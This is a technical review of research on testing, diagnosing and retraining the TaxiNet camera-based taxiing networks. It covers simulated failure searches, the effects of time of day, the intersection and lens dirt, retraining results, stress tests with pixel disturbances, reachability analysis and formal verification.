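The results need not conflict, since a single mark and a long stretch of rubber affect steering differently. Torfah and colleagues point out that the aircraft can recover from a small patch, which may cause errors only briefly, while a longer region can cause a series of errors. The illustrative steering rule from Katz and colleagues gives an idea of the difference for an aircraft rolling along the centerline at 5 m/s when the network's position estimate becomes 2 m too high.

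- If the error lasts one second, or 5 m of runway, the aircraft strays at most about 24 cm before it returns.
- If it lasts ten seconds, or 50 m of runway, the aircraft strays about 1.8 m, which breaks Boeing's 1.5 m requirement.

A test with a single mark could easily miss the danger of a long region.

A black stretch over the centerline is also worse than a dark shape near it because, like the intersection, it removes the feature the network is supposed to find.

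The networks may have differed too. Torfah and colleagues describe training images labelled with CTE, while the 2020 network estimated both CTE and HE. The 2020 results by distance also suggest some difference between the studies. If the same skid marks had caused the 2020 network to fail as often, its performance should have dipped near 305 m as it did near the intersection, but Fremont and colleagues report similar behavior along the rest of the runway. The simulated runway surface might have changed between the studies, or the 2020 network might have been less affected by the rubber, but the published evidence doesn't show which.

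The 2020 result is too narrow to justify designers no longer testing tire marks. The relevant feature is how much of the centerline the rubber hides and for how long.

### Starting position

Some runs failed even in the late morning and away from the intersection. Fremont and colleagues traced some of these failures to the aircraft starting at an extreme angle or far from the centerline.

These starts leave less room for error because the aircraft has only 10 seconds to reach the 1.5 m band. They also give the camera a worse view. Chakraborty and Bansal mapped the Stanford network's errors for different positions and headings, and found the largest errors when the aircraft was near an edge and pointed away from the center, where the camera sees less of the runway.

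Training data can also contribute to failures, as Păsăreanu and colleagues suggested for their Boeing network. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) examined a training set for ACT in which the aircraft always began at one end of the runway and drove down it normally. The paper notes that this set doesn't cover an aircraft entering the runway halfway along, a starting point that the Berkeley search included.

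With the 40-foot limit, ACT succeeded much more often when it started to the left of the centerline than to the right. The Stanford network shows the same asymmetry, and the evidence there suggests that the cause is the camera's position on the right wing. When the aircraft is left of the centerline, the camera is closer to the middle of the runway and has a wider view of it than when the aircraft is on the right.

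Chakraborty and Bansal also calculated which starting positions would be unsafe if the network's estimates were perfect. Those positions were symmetrical, so the imbalance came from the vision side of the system and not from how the aircraft moves. For ACT, the NASA researchers do not identify the cause and suggest examining the training data, the camera's placement and the controller.

### Brightness, contrast and dirt on the lens

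The Berkeley program varied the scene but assumed a clean, correctly adjusted camera. He et al. used ACT to test the effects of camera faults.

One experiment varied the brightness and contrast of the pictures. Low contrast gave a washed-out view, as in fog. The aircraft always started from the same position and heading, and each run lasted 1,500 pictures. ACT was very sensitive to both settings. In most failed runs, the aircraft veered left and eventually drove off the runway into the grass.

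The border between safe and unsafe settings wasn't a straight line, so separate limits for brightness and contrast would describe it poorly. A combination might fail even if each setting were acceptable by itself.

In one failure, the aircraft never moved because it had run out of fuel. An automatic score doesn't distinguish this kind of simulation problem from a vision error, so it helps to look at individual counterexamples before blaming the network.

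In a second experiment, the NASA team put a black square, 10 pixels wide, over different parts of the picture to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. The square made little difference in most places, but performance dropped drastically when it covered a few areas, mainly near the horizon and near the aircraft's front wheel.

Dirt on the lens can affect the system for longer than the harmless tire mark, which the aircraft rolls past. The dirt stays in the same part of every picture, so any error it causes can persist for the whole run. Even a small spot could therefore cause the constant bias that holds an aircraft away from the centerline.

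### Network or controller

A run can fail because the network gives wrong estimates or because the controller responds badly to correct ones. To distinguish these causes, the Berkeley team reran the counterexamples they had found, giving the controller the true CTE and HE from X-Plane instead of the network's estimates.

Every run in this fault localization test met the weaker specification. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the network's wrong estimates caused all the failures.

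The result also confirms that the test conditions were fair. Extreme starts made the task harder for the network but not impossible for the aircraft. The Stanford tests, however, included some starts so close to the edge that even perfect estimates could not have kept the aircraft on the runway.

Because the team replaced both estimates at once, the test doesn't show whether errors in CTE or in HE contributed more to the failures. Running the counterexamples with only one estimate replaced by its true value would help to answer that and show engineers which output to improve first.

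The test also doesn't show that the controller is as good as it could be. It works with perfect estimates, but no real network will provide them, and some controllers tolerate errors better than others. He and Schumann compared two networks that ACT's designers supplied. One had a small bias when the aircraft was on the negative side of the centerline, and the other made substantial errors at larger positive offsets. Both still performed satisfactorily in complete runs down the runway, which He and Schumann attribute to the controller's robustness.

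## Retraining and how the failure rates changed

When the controller received the true CTE and HE, it passed every test that TaxiNet had failed. The Berkeley team therefore left the controller unchanged and trained three new versions of the network from scratch: generic, Halton and specialized. They trained each version on its own set of simulated pictures.

### One picture per scene

Fremont and colleagues reused the Scenic program from the search to generate training pictures for the generic network. Each time the program drew a time of day, weather and starting position at random, X-Plane rendered the scene and the team saved a single picture. Labelling took no extra work, because the simulator provides the aircraft's true CTE and HE. The team generated the Halton network's pictures with the same program, but used a Halton sequence instead of random draws.

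One picture per scene gives a more varied training set than recordings of whole drives would. Fremont and colleagues do not give the size of their set, but suppose it had 10,000 pictures. Recording 333 drives of 30 seconds each, at one picture per second, would produce about that many pictures but only 333 combinations of weather and starting time. Many of the pictures would also show an aircraft that had already settled near the centerline. Păsăreanu and colleagues blamed this kind of training for poor estimates far from the centerline. One picture per scene would give 10,000 combinations, with the aircraft more than 1.5 m off the centerline in about 81% of the pictures.

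The team kept the training and validation sets the same size as the original network's. A validation set is a separate group of pictures that developers typically use to monitor training. The team also kept the same hyperparameters, which are settings such as how strongly each batch of pictures changes the network. Any improvement in the new networks therefore had to come from the choice of pictures or from chance in the training.

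Neither the generic nor the Halton training set used the counterexamples. The team had written the Scenic program before they knew where TaxiNet failed, so they could have trained both networks without running any tests. The gains of these two networks are evidence that broad training data helps. Only the specialized network's training used the diagnosis.

### Failure rates before and after

The team scored the new networks against the weaker specification, as they had scored the original. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

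| Network | Met the specification | Left the runway | Share of failures that left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% | 20% |
| Generic | 82% | 3.9% | 22% |
| Halton | 83% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Specialized | 86% | 0.5% | 4% |

With the generic network, the failure rate fell from 44.8% to 18%. Runway departures fell in about the same proportion, so the share of failures in which the aircraft left the runway barely changed. The Halton network failed nearly as often as the generic one, but the aircraft left the runway in only about one in 28 of its failures. Fremont and colleagues describe the Halton network's departure rate as a 15-fold improvement over the original network's.

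The paper does not explain why the Halton network left the runway so much less often than the generic one. The more evenly spread Halton set may have included unusual combinations that the generic set missed, such as a steep angle near the intersection under dark cloud, but this is conjecture and seems a weak explanation for a sixfold difference. The two sets would have nearly the same mix of each individual feature and differ only in finer combinations. For example, a random set of 10,000 pictures would include about 750, give or take 50, from the 150 m stretch around the intersection, while a Halton set would include almost exactly 750. The generic network may simply have had a slightly unlucky training run.

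### Which failures disappeared

Retraining made performance consistent from 6 am to 6 pm, both on average and for each cloud type. This includes clear skies, so the aircraft's shadow no longer caused the strong afternoon fluctuations.

This result helps to explain the original failures. With the same amount of data and the same training settings, a network learned to handle dim mornings and shadows once its training pictures included enough of them. Pictures taken in those conditions must therefore contain the information needed to find the centerline. This fits the explanation suggested by NASA's tests of ACT, whose training pictures were all taken at 9 am.

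Fremont and colleagues report that the Halton network still did not handle the intersection well, although its departure rate suggests that its errors there were much smaller than the original network's. About 7.5% of test runs start in the 150 m window where the original network veered off. Even if all of the Halton network's departures had started in that window, only 8% of the runs from there would have left the runway. With the original network, a typical run from the worst part of the window left the runway.

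The intersection also cannot account for most of the remaining failures if the trouble spot was still about 150 m long. Even if every run that started in that stretch had failed, those runs would have contributed only 7.5 points to the Halton network's 17% failure rate. At least 9.5% of all runs must therefore have failed after starting elsewhere.

Some of these runs probably started far from the line or at a steep angle. Others started near the beginning of the runway, where the team's plot shows that the retrained network also had difficulty. Fremont and colleagues do not explain why, but runways commonly begin with broad white stripes and a large painted number, which may have misled a network trained to find a white line. The original network had not done noticeably worse there, but it failed so often everywhere that a small drop in performance would have been hard to see.

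### Emphasizing the intersection

To improve the results at the intersection, the team changed the Scenic program so that more of the training images came from there. They also added images from the beginning of the runway. They trained the specialized network on these images and validated it on the same set as the generic network.

| Distance along the runway | Share of generic pictures | Share of specialized pictures | Change |
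|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% | × 1.75 |
| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% | × 0.25 |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% | × 2.5 |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% | × 0.25 |

The training set stayed the same size, so each extra picture of the intersection replaced one from elsewhere. The new weights caused 45% of the pictures to be replaced in this way. The two stretches whose share was cut to a quarter make up 60% of the runway but supplied only 15% of the training set. In a set of 10,000, the number of cloudless pictures from those stretches in any given hour of the day would drop from about 56 to about 14.

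The specialized network did significantly better near the intersection. The aircraft rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centerline, violating Boeing's 1.5 m requirement. Over the rest of the runway, the network did worse than the generic and Halton networks. Fremont and colleagues infer that further gains might need larger training sets.

Given the weights, that is a natural reading for the two stretches where training pictures were thinned out. The weights do not explain a decline in the first 400 m, which had more training pictures than before. If "the rest of the runway" includes that stretch, something else must have contributed. Perhaps the network was too small to learn the intersection without losing some accuracy elsewhere.

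Two things explain why the overall pass rate rose while performance on most of the runway got worse. First, the team's plot by distance shows median robustness. If the median in some stretch falls from +0.9 to +0.6, performance there is worse, but most runs still pass. Second, a large gain in one stretch can outweigh small losses elsewhere. A fifth of the test runs start between 1,200 and 1,600 m, so a gain of 15 points there raises the overall pass rate by 3 points, which is the difference between the Halton and specialized networks. Each point lost across the other four fifths of the runs cancels 4 of those 15 points.

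Fremont and colleagues attribute the higher overall rate to the improvement near the intersection. Since the typical run at the intersection still failed, the extra passes must have come from a minority of runs there or from the stretches just before and after it.

The paper does not explain why the aircraft kept straying, but the missing markings at the crossing may be the reason. More training can teach a network to use other cues, such as the line where the pavement meets the grass, but these may not be enough to locate the aircraft to within 1.5 m. In that case, no number of extra training pictures would be enough, and the system would need to remember earlier pictures or use a second sensor.

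All the pictures also showed the same crossing on the same runway, so the specialized network may have learned what that crossing looks like. In that case, the improvement would not carry over to another airport.

### A failure distribution learned automatically

The team had chosen the specialized weights by looking at a plot. They also tried to get such a distribution automatically, by applying cross-entropy sampling to the generic network. The search began with the original Scenic program, in which each 200 m of runway has a 10% share, and shifted toward conditions with low scores. After about 1,200 runs, the shares were:

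- 1,400–1,600 m: about 79%
- 1,200–1,400 m: 16%
- 0–200 m: 5%
- everywhere else: about 1% in total

These are the places where the generic and Halton networks did worst, and they lie within the ranges that the team had emphasized by hand. The search found them with less than a third as many runs as the random test, and nobody had to interpret a plot. A plot of failures against distance along one runway is easy enough to read, so the method would be more useful for failures that depend on several features at once, which plots of one feature at a time can hide.

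The learned shares differ from the actual distribution of failures. The generic network failed in 18% of all runs, and only 10% of runs started between 1,400 and 1,600 m, so this stretch could account for at most 56% of the failures. The sampler gave it 79%, because it gave more weight to the place where the aircraft strayed furthest than to places where it failed by a small margin.

The learned distribution would also be far more lopsided than the handwritten one if it supplied the whole training set. Only about 1% of the pictures would cover 1,400 m of runway, or 70% of the total. The team used it only to add pictures to a set that already covered everything else.

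### Adding pictures to an existing set

In this last experiment, the team took the generic network and continued its training for 20 more epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set. They enlarged the generic training and validation sets by 20%, using a different kind of picture in each of three versions:

1. more pictures from the generic program, as a baseline;
2. pictures drawn from the learned failure distribution;
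3. pictures from 1,350 to 1,550 m only, around the intersection.

The 20% addition in the third version more than doubles the stretch's share of the pictures, from 10% to 25%. The stretch is 200 m long, a tenth of the runway, so 10 of every 100 generic pictures come from it, and adding 20 more makes 30 out of 120. The table gives the same calculation for the other versions, with the learned distribution treated as even within each 200 m.

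| Pictures added to the generic set | Share from 1,350–1,550 m | Met the specification |
|---|---|---|
| None (generic network) | 10% | 82% |
| Generic | 10% | 85% |
| Learned failures | about 19% | 82% |
| Intersection only | 25% | 73% |

Adding ordinary pictures worked best, and adding only intersection pictures left the network worse than before. Fremont and colleagues attribute the baseline's gain to its larger training set. The 20 extra epochs could also have helped. Separating the two effects would require training a version for the extra epochs without new pictures.

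The baseline came within a percentage point of the specialized network's 86%, even though it was trained without any information about where the failures were. Fremont and colleagues conclude that they could not get better performance from this kind of iterative retraining than from generating a larger training set from scratch.

They do not explain the drop to 73%. The most obvious explanation, that the intersection took up too much of the data, can't be the whole cause, because the specialized network had the same share of intersection pictures and met the specification in 86% of runs. Half of its pictures came from 1,200–1,600 m, and half of those from the middle 200 m, which makes 25%. It did better even though it had far fewer pictures of the ordinary runway than the network that scored 73%.

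The two experiments differed in other ways, any of which might matter, though all of this is conjecture:

- The specialized network started from scratch, while the 73% network had already learned from the generic pictures. Further training on new material can make a network worse at what it knew, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, which Chakraborty and colleagues also discuss for a retrained Stanford network. Here the old pictures were still in the set, which should have limited the damage.
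- The specialized network's validation set had the generic mix. The 73% network's validation set included the extra intersection pictures, so if the team used it to decide which version to keep, the choice would have favored performance at the intersection.
- The specialized set also emphasized the approaches to the intersection and the beginning of the runway, where the 73% network got no extra pictures.

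The intersection pictures may also be harmful in themselves. If a picture does not show where the centerline is, the network can reduce its average training error by estimating a value near the middle of the possible range. The network might then also favor middle values on ordinary stretches, where it would underestimate large deviations from the centerline and the controller would steer back too weakly.

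### Why similar methods worked on car detectors

Training on counterexamples had worked in earlier Berkeley research. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) used it to improve a network that finds cars in pictures. A program pasted one to three cars onto road scenes, varied 14 features such as position and brightness, and kept the pictures the network got wrong. They added 750 of these to a training set of 1,500 pictures and saved another 750 for testing.

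Precision is the share of the network's detections that are real cars, and recall is the share of real cars that it detects. On test sets made of counterexamples, random sampling and Halton sampling each raised both measures by more than 14 points on average. Ordinary augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing pictures, raised them by less than 5 points. The network did not get worse on the original test set, where both measures stayed above 98% in three successive cycles that each added between 8% and 50% extra pictures. The reported values are averages over five experiments.

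The cross-entropy results fit the TaxiNet pattern better. Pictures found by cross-entropy sampling improved precision about as much as the others, but raised recall by only 6 points. Dreossi and colleagues found that Halton sampling did best overall and credited the diversity of its pictures. They likewise recommend passive samplers for diverse sets and active ones for quickly finding similar counterexamples in their 2019 description of VerifAI, which has this augmentation scheme built in. The pictures in TaxiNet's learned failure distribution were extremely similar, with 95% coming from one 400 m stretch.

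The two studies also count different things as counterexamples. Dreossi and colleagues added only pictures that the car detector had got wrong. In a TaxiNet counterexample, the network may estimate the first picture correctly and go wrong ten seconds later. If the team saved one picture from the start of each scene, as they did for the generic set, the network may already have estimated many of the added pictures correctly.

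The team gave difficult scenes a larger share of the specialized network's fixed-size training set, an idea that comes from *Scenic* (2018), the paper that introduced the language. In one experiment in that paper, the researchers replaced 5% of a car detector's 5,000 training pictures with scenes in which one car partly hides another. Precision on such scenes rose from 62.8% to 68.9%. Performance on ordinary pictures stayed the same, possibly because the replacement was much smaller than the 45% shift in the specialized TaxiNet set.

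A second experiment in the same paper is closer to the intersection result. The detector had mistaken one nearby car for three. Replacing 10% of the training set with varied pictures of nearby cars raised precision from 82.9% to 87.4%. When the new pictures also had to show the car at a shallow angle, as in the original mistake, precision reached only 84.0%. The researchers suspected the network had adapted too closely to the narrow range of angles. A set of pictures from 200 m of one runway is similarly narrow.

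Other researchers have also had mixed results with training on failures. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Wang and colleagues, who used cross-entropy sampling to find counterexamples for a learned braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control. Training on the counterexamples made both controllers safer. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) covers much smaller problems, for which the researchers could check every possible input. Enriching the training data with difficult cases removed all failures from a histogram task in each of five training runs. In a sorting task, it fixed the five targeted inputs but increased the total number of failures, which a test limited to those five inputs would have missed.

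### How far the numbers can be trusted

The improvement from 55% to more than 80% is far too large to come from the random choice of test runs. Fremont and colleagues tested the generic network in about 4,000 runs. If they used as many for the others, the Halton network left the runway about 24 times and the specialized one about 20 times. Chance could easily produce a gap of four runs, so the rates of 0.6% and 0.5% do not show which network is safer. The difference between the pass rates of 82% and 83% could also be chance, since its 95% margin is about 1.7 points. The specialized network's 3-point lead over the Halton network, however, is larger than chance would normally produce.

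These margins don't account for chance in the training itself. Training normally starts from random values, set by a number called a seed, and a different seed produces a somewhat different network from the same pictures. Fremont and colleagues report only one network for each training method, so a second generic network, trained with a new seed, might have scored 84%, or left the runway in 1% of runs.

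Evidence from other systems suggests that such variation can be large. In the *Scenic* experiment with partly hidden cars, the researchers trained the detector eight times on different random selections of pictures, and its precision on those scenes had a spread of ±6.1 points before they added any difficult pictures. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares networks that control a robot arm. Four copies of one network, trained on the same number of demonstrations with different seeds, failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 attempts. For another type of network in the study, results varied between seeds no more than chance would explain. Finding out which case TaxiNet resembles would require training it several times.

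In a second round of experiments, the team repeated part of the first round with Berkeley's own copy of the network. The results of the two rounds agreed, so the main findings are unlikely to depend on one particular network. Without the first round's numbers, however, it is unknown how much the results varied.

A more basic limitation is that the training and test scenes came from the same program. Retraining used the same runway, simulator, cloud types and range of starting positions as the tests. Fremont and colleagues do not describe the original network's training pictures, which may have matched the tests much less closely. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the retrained networks' closer match to the test conditions. Testing all four networks on a runway that none was trained on would show how much of the improvement carries over.

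Even under these favorable conditions, the best network failed in 14% of runs, a rate that Fremont and colleagues call "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system". It left the runway in one run out of 200, or about once per 100 minutes of simulated taxiing. They went through the cycle of searching, diagnosing and retraining once. Their plans include repeating the cycle, enlarging the training set and trying a more complex network.

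Later researchers have automated more of that cycle. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (Rasul and Yoon, 2026) retrains a network that finds landing pads for a drone. After each training run, Rasul and Yoon count the successful landings in a simulator, and a statistical model uses the counts to set how much to vary the size and brightness of the next training pictures. Each round of training thus depends on how well the whole system performs, whereas the TaxiNet team chose the new pictures by hand after one round of tests. Rasul and Yoon also turned off the random changes their training software normally makes to pictures, because they made results vary between training runs. The method improved landing performance, but only in simulation.

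*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes an alternative to retraining on more pictures. The method calculates which future states a controller can reach and uses the result to constrain the repair, with the aim that the repaired controller will pass a formal safety check. Retraining on more pictures does not guarantee that a controller will pass. However, the method applies to a particular class of controllers, and using it on TaxiNet would require a mathematical description of how the camera picture changes with the aircraft's position. The Berkeley team relied on the simulator for this.

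## Other searches for failures in TaxiNet networks

The Berkeley team's random search found many failures, but no number of successful runs proves that failure is impossible. Other researchers have used different search methods, mostly on the small Stanford network.

### Adaptive stress testing

Julian and colleagues, from Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center, looked for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that makes the Stanford network steer the aircraft off the taxiway. Their method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. Here the program controls the disturbances, while the network under test stays fixed. A run counts as a failure if the aircraft gets more than 10 m from the centerline. Otherwise, the run ends after 200 m of taxiway.

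The reward at each step is:

- 0 if the aircraft has left the taxiway;
- log p(a) while the run continues, where a is the disturbance and p(a) its likelihood;
- −α − β × (distance from failure) if the run ends with the aircraft still on the taxiway.

The constants α and β are very large, so any failure gets a higher reward than any safe run, and a near miss gets a higher reward than a run down the middle. For a sequence that causes a failure, the total reward is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its disturbances. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, this sum is the log-likelihood of the whole sequence, so the most likely failure has the highest reward.

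Choosing a disturbance freely would require setting 128 numbers for every picture, one per pixel. Julian and colleagues reduced the choice to a single number, δ, the most that any pixel may change. For each δ, they used Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to find the most damaging disturbance within that limit.

Each Marabou query checks whether any change of at most δ per pixel can raise the rudder command by at least ε. Marabou either returns a disturbed image that does so or proves that none exists. The researchers ran ten queries at once with different values of ε, kept the interval between the largest ε for which Marabou found an image and the smallest for which it proved there was none, and repeated the search within that interval. Each round shrinks the interval to an eleventh of its size. They stopped at a width of 0.003, which under their steering rule is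 equivalent to moving the position estimate by 0.2 m.

The learning program therefore chooses only the strength of the disturbance and its direction, which is given by the sign of δ. The likelihood of each disturbance comes from a bell curve centered on zero, so small ones count as more likely than large ones.

### What the stress tests found

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the camera takes one picture per second. The table gives the results when the program could choose only a full-strength push in one direction or the other.

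| Change per pixel | Outcome | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | stays within 5 m of the centerline | – |
| 0.027 | no failure found | – |
| 0.028 | leaves the taxiway after 26 steps | −125.8 |
| 0.035 | leaves after 21 steps | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | leaves after 11 steps | −98.1 |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 levels on the usual 256-level gray scale. At 0.040, pushing the same way at every step was enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway. At 0.035 it wasn't, and the program had to turn the aircraft right first and then sharply left. When the program had six strengths to choose from, it made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centerline until it left the taxiway.

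Random disturbances had far less effect than those found by Marabou. For each picture, the researchers tried 5,000 random patterns and kept the one that changed the output most, but at a strength of 0.035 the aircraft never went beyond 5 m. Random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out, while Marabou finds changes that all push the output the same way. If a network weighted all 128 pixels equally, a random pattern of full-strength changes would typically shift its output by about an eleventh of the worst case, and the largest of 5,000 such shifts would be about a third of it.

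The search over pixels also gave engineers useful information by exposing a weakness that depends on a feature of the scene. The worst disturbances darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway, and the aircraft crossed the centerline in a gap between two painted dashes. To check whether the gap mattered, Julian and colleagues replayed the disturbance strategy from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway otherwise.

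Sampled simulation would have been very unlikely to find these sequences. Marabou can also prove that no stronger disturbance exists for a given picture, which sampling can't do, but the proof covers only that picture. The search over whole sequences is trial and error from one starting point, so finding no failure at 0.027 doesn't guarantee that none exists.

The six-strength search at 0.035 didn't find the most likely failure. It returned a sequence with a log-likelihood of −249.5, even though it could have used the two-strength sequence that scored −147.9. The likelihood model also overstates how likely the worst case is, because it depends only on δ. It gives Marabou's carefully arranged pattern the same likelihood as a harmless pattern of the same strength, although noise would almost never produce Marabou's. The scores can rank failures, but they don't estimate how often one would happen.

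### Why the ordinary runs looked so good

Before the stress tests, Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations without disturbances, 100 for each of four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was 0.287 m from the centerline on average and 1.015 m at most, and its heading error was always under 2°. These results seem far better than the Berkeley baseline, in which nearly half the runs failed.

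Much of the gap comes from the tests themselves.

| | Stanford and NASA | Berkeley baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 9 am to 3 pm | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Sideways start | up to 5 m | up to 8 m |
| Starting heading | up to 20° | up to 30° |
| Measurement | position after 20 s | worst position from 10 s to 30 s |

Only about 21% of the Berkeley runs would have met the first three Stanford limits (1/2 × 5/8 × 2/3). The Stanford hours also leave out the early morning, when Boeing's network consistently failed. The measurement is also more lenient, because an aircraft that strays at second 15 and returns by second 20 still gets a good result.

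The networks also receive very different pictures. The Stanford software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, divides the rest into 128 boxes and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each box, which keeps thin white lines visible. It then shifts all the values so that they average 0.5. Dim and bright pictures therefore reach the network with the same average brightness, which should help prevent the kind of morning failure that the Berkeley team found.

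About a third of the 400 runs would have fallen between 1 and 3 pm, when a shadow can be in view on clear days. Their good results fit the later finding that shadows hardly affected the Stanford network. But 400 successes can't rule out rare failures. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.75% at the 95% confidence level.

### Computing the unsafe starting positions

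In 2022, Chakraborty and Bansal worked backward from failures, which they defined as the aircraft being at least 10 m from the centerline. They computed every starting position and heading that leads to failure, a set called a backward reachable tube.

The calculation has two stages. In the first, X-Plane renders one picture at each point of a grid covering 22 m across the runway, 150 m along it and 56° of heading. Each dimension has 101 values, so the grid has just over a million points. The Stanford network and its steering rule turn each picture into a command, so the researchers know which way the aircraft will move from each point.

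The second stage computes a value for each point, working backward from the end of the run. At the end, a point's value is its margin, 10 − |CTE|. One short step earlier, the value is the smaller of the point's margin and the value already computed for the place the aircraft reaches after the step. For example, if the margin is 1.2 m now but the next place has a value of −0.3, the current point's value is −0.3. After enough steps, each point's value is the smallest margin in the whole run that starts there, and zero or less means that the aircraft leaves the runway. This is the robustness value from the earlier sections, with a 10 m limit, computed for a million starts at once.

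The method is fast because it uses each picture many times. Two runs that pass through the same place share the same future, so the method doesn't have to simulate it twice. Chakraborty and Bansal needed about 6.5 hours, and they estimate that separate simulations from all the grid points would take 67.5 days. Those figures are for a complete map. A random search took 145 simulations on average, or under 15 minutes at 6 seconds each, to find the failure in which the network follows a marking at the side of the runway. But the map also shows how far each failure region extends and how it changes from morning to night.

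A grid becomes impractical as conditions are added, because each new one multiplies the number of points. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the grid calculation with a neural network that learns the value function from about a million sampled pictures. They covered three times of day and two cloud conditions, with a separate model for each of five runways. The new method took 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid on the same problem, and they expect a larger saving for systems with more variables.

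Both versions give an approximation rather than a proof. The grid has a point only every 1.5 m along the runway, and the learned version can be wrong anywhere. Both also assume that the position, time of day and clouds fully determine the picture, and that X-Plane draws it correctly. The 2024 calculation covers only the next 10 seconds, so it would miss a drift that takes half a minute.

### Retraining on the computed failures

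Chakraborty and colleagues also used the unsafe region to improve the Stanford network. They took pictures from that region at Grant County International Airport, in clear weather in the morning and at night, and labelled them with the true position and heading. They added these pictures to the public data used to train the original network and continued training with the same settings. They had to increase the share of failures in the training set to give them enough influence.

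Retraining reduced the volume of the unsafe region by 20%. It also reduced the network's estimation error by 10% over 125 randomly chosen runs on a runway in Atlanta that was not in the retraining pictures. The paper gives no absolute volumes for this experiment, but elsewhere it reports that the unmodified controller's unsafe region covers 25.75% of the starting conditions. If that figure applies here and the reduction is relative, the unsafe region covered about 20.6% after retraining.

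The retrained network did worse from some starting positions in Atlanta. It also failed where another runway joins from the right, a feature missing from the added pictures. The Berkeley team's network had trouble at a crossing too, even after training on many pictures of it.

Adding pictures of failures left the overall pass rate at 82% in the Berkeley experiment. One possible reason for the difference from the Stanford result is that Berkeley's generic network had already trained on varied scenes from the whole runway, while the Stanford network's original data may have left gaps that were easier to fill. We can't tell from these studies, because they changed different networks in different ways and measured different things.

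In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) had earlier used computed failures to train a program that gives warnings during operation. The program does not change the steering network.

### Pixel noise and a stated confidence

SAVER, the 2024 toolbox by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, still uses random simulation but calculates in advance how many runs are enough. In their test of the Stanford network, the aircraft started 322 m down the runway and, as in the earlier steering example, 5 m from the centerline and pointing 10° outward. Random noise disturbed every pixel of the reduced picture. The aircraft had to be within 1 m of the centerline 100 m later, with a probability of at least 90%.

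For a tolerance ε on every estimated probability, and a chance β that the tolerance fails to hold, the number of runs must be at least

N = ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, N is 381. The simulations took two hours, and the aircraft did not meet the requirement. For 90% of the runs to stay within the limit, the researchers had to widen it by 0.9 m, to 1.9 m. A second method in the toolbox uses only 126 runs and takes the worst of them, which gave a limit of 2.25 m.

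The tolerance is so wide that, although the 1.9 m limit covers 90% of the simulated runs, the true probability of staying inside it could be from 80% to 100%. The paper doesn't report what share of runs ended within 1 m, and only a share below 80% would firmly rule out a true probability of 90%. It also doesn't give a result for the same start without noise, so the noise may not have caused all of the deviation.

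This result is consistent with the stress tests, in which random disturbances never pushed the aircraft past 5 m. Noise can easily push an aircraft more than 1 m off course without sending it off the runway.

SAVER also relies on sampled simulation, so it can't exclude a rare failure. But it adds an error bound that holds whatever the network's errors look like, provided that the runs are independent and the noise matches what a camera would produce. Noise that changes with every picture is also a milder test than a persistent disturbance, such as dirt on the lens.

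### Proofs about Boeing's other networks

Researchers have also used formal proofs to check Boeing's networks, but not TaxiNet. In 2021, Kouvaros and colleagues used a verifier called Venus on Boeing's obstacle recognizer and its landing-collision predictor. Venus translates a network and a property to check into a set of equations and inequalities whose solutions are counterexamples, so the property holds if there are no solutions.

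The obstacle recognizer has roughly 100,000 artificial neurons and takes color pictures of 255 × 255 pixels. The researchers tested whether any change of up to a given size per pixel could alter the label of a picture the network had classified correctly. They chose 20 such pictures and allowed two hours for each.

| Change per pixel | Label proved stable | Counterexample found | No answer in two hours |
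|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The collision predictor was much easier to check because it receives only eight numbers, such as the speeds and headings of the two vehicles. Venus finished each check in under a second. In 50 safe situations, no change within the tested limits turned the prediction into a collision warning. Of 50 situations that ended in a collision, the warning held in 48 under small changes and in 45 under the largest.

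Unlike simulation, a proof of this kind covers every possible change within the limit. But each proof applies to a single input rather than a whole run, and for the picture network each took about 40 minutes even at the smallest limit.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

A proof about the whole control loop needs a mathematical description of every picture the camera might take from a given position, and nobody can write one down for a real runway. In 2021, Katz and colleagues instead used a neural network to generate the pictures.

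They took 10,000 X-Plane pictures from a 200 m stretch beginning about 300 m down the Grant County runway, reduced them to 8 × 16 pixels, and used them to train a generative adversarial network. In this kind of training, one network generates pictures and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, so the first learns to generate more convincing pictures. The trained generator takes as input the aircraft's position and heading and two other numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between pictures taken from the same position, such as how much of a centerline dash is visible.

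Connecting the generator's output to the Stanford network's input gives a single network that goes from four numbers to a steering command. Verification tools can analyze this far more easily than one with 128 pixel inputs. The analysis then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide all positions and headings into small cells.
2. For each cell, have a verifier compute the range of steering commands that any picture from the generator could cause.
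3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat from those cells, and check whether the aircraft can get to a forbidden one.

The ranges are always rounded outward, so if no path leads to a forbidden cell, none exists in the modelled system. A path that does appear may come only from the rounding, so it doesn't prove that the modelled system can reach a forbidden cell.

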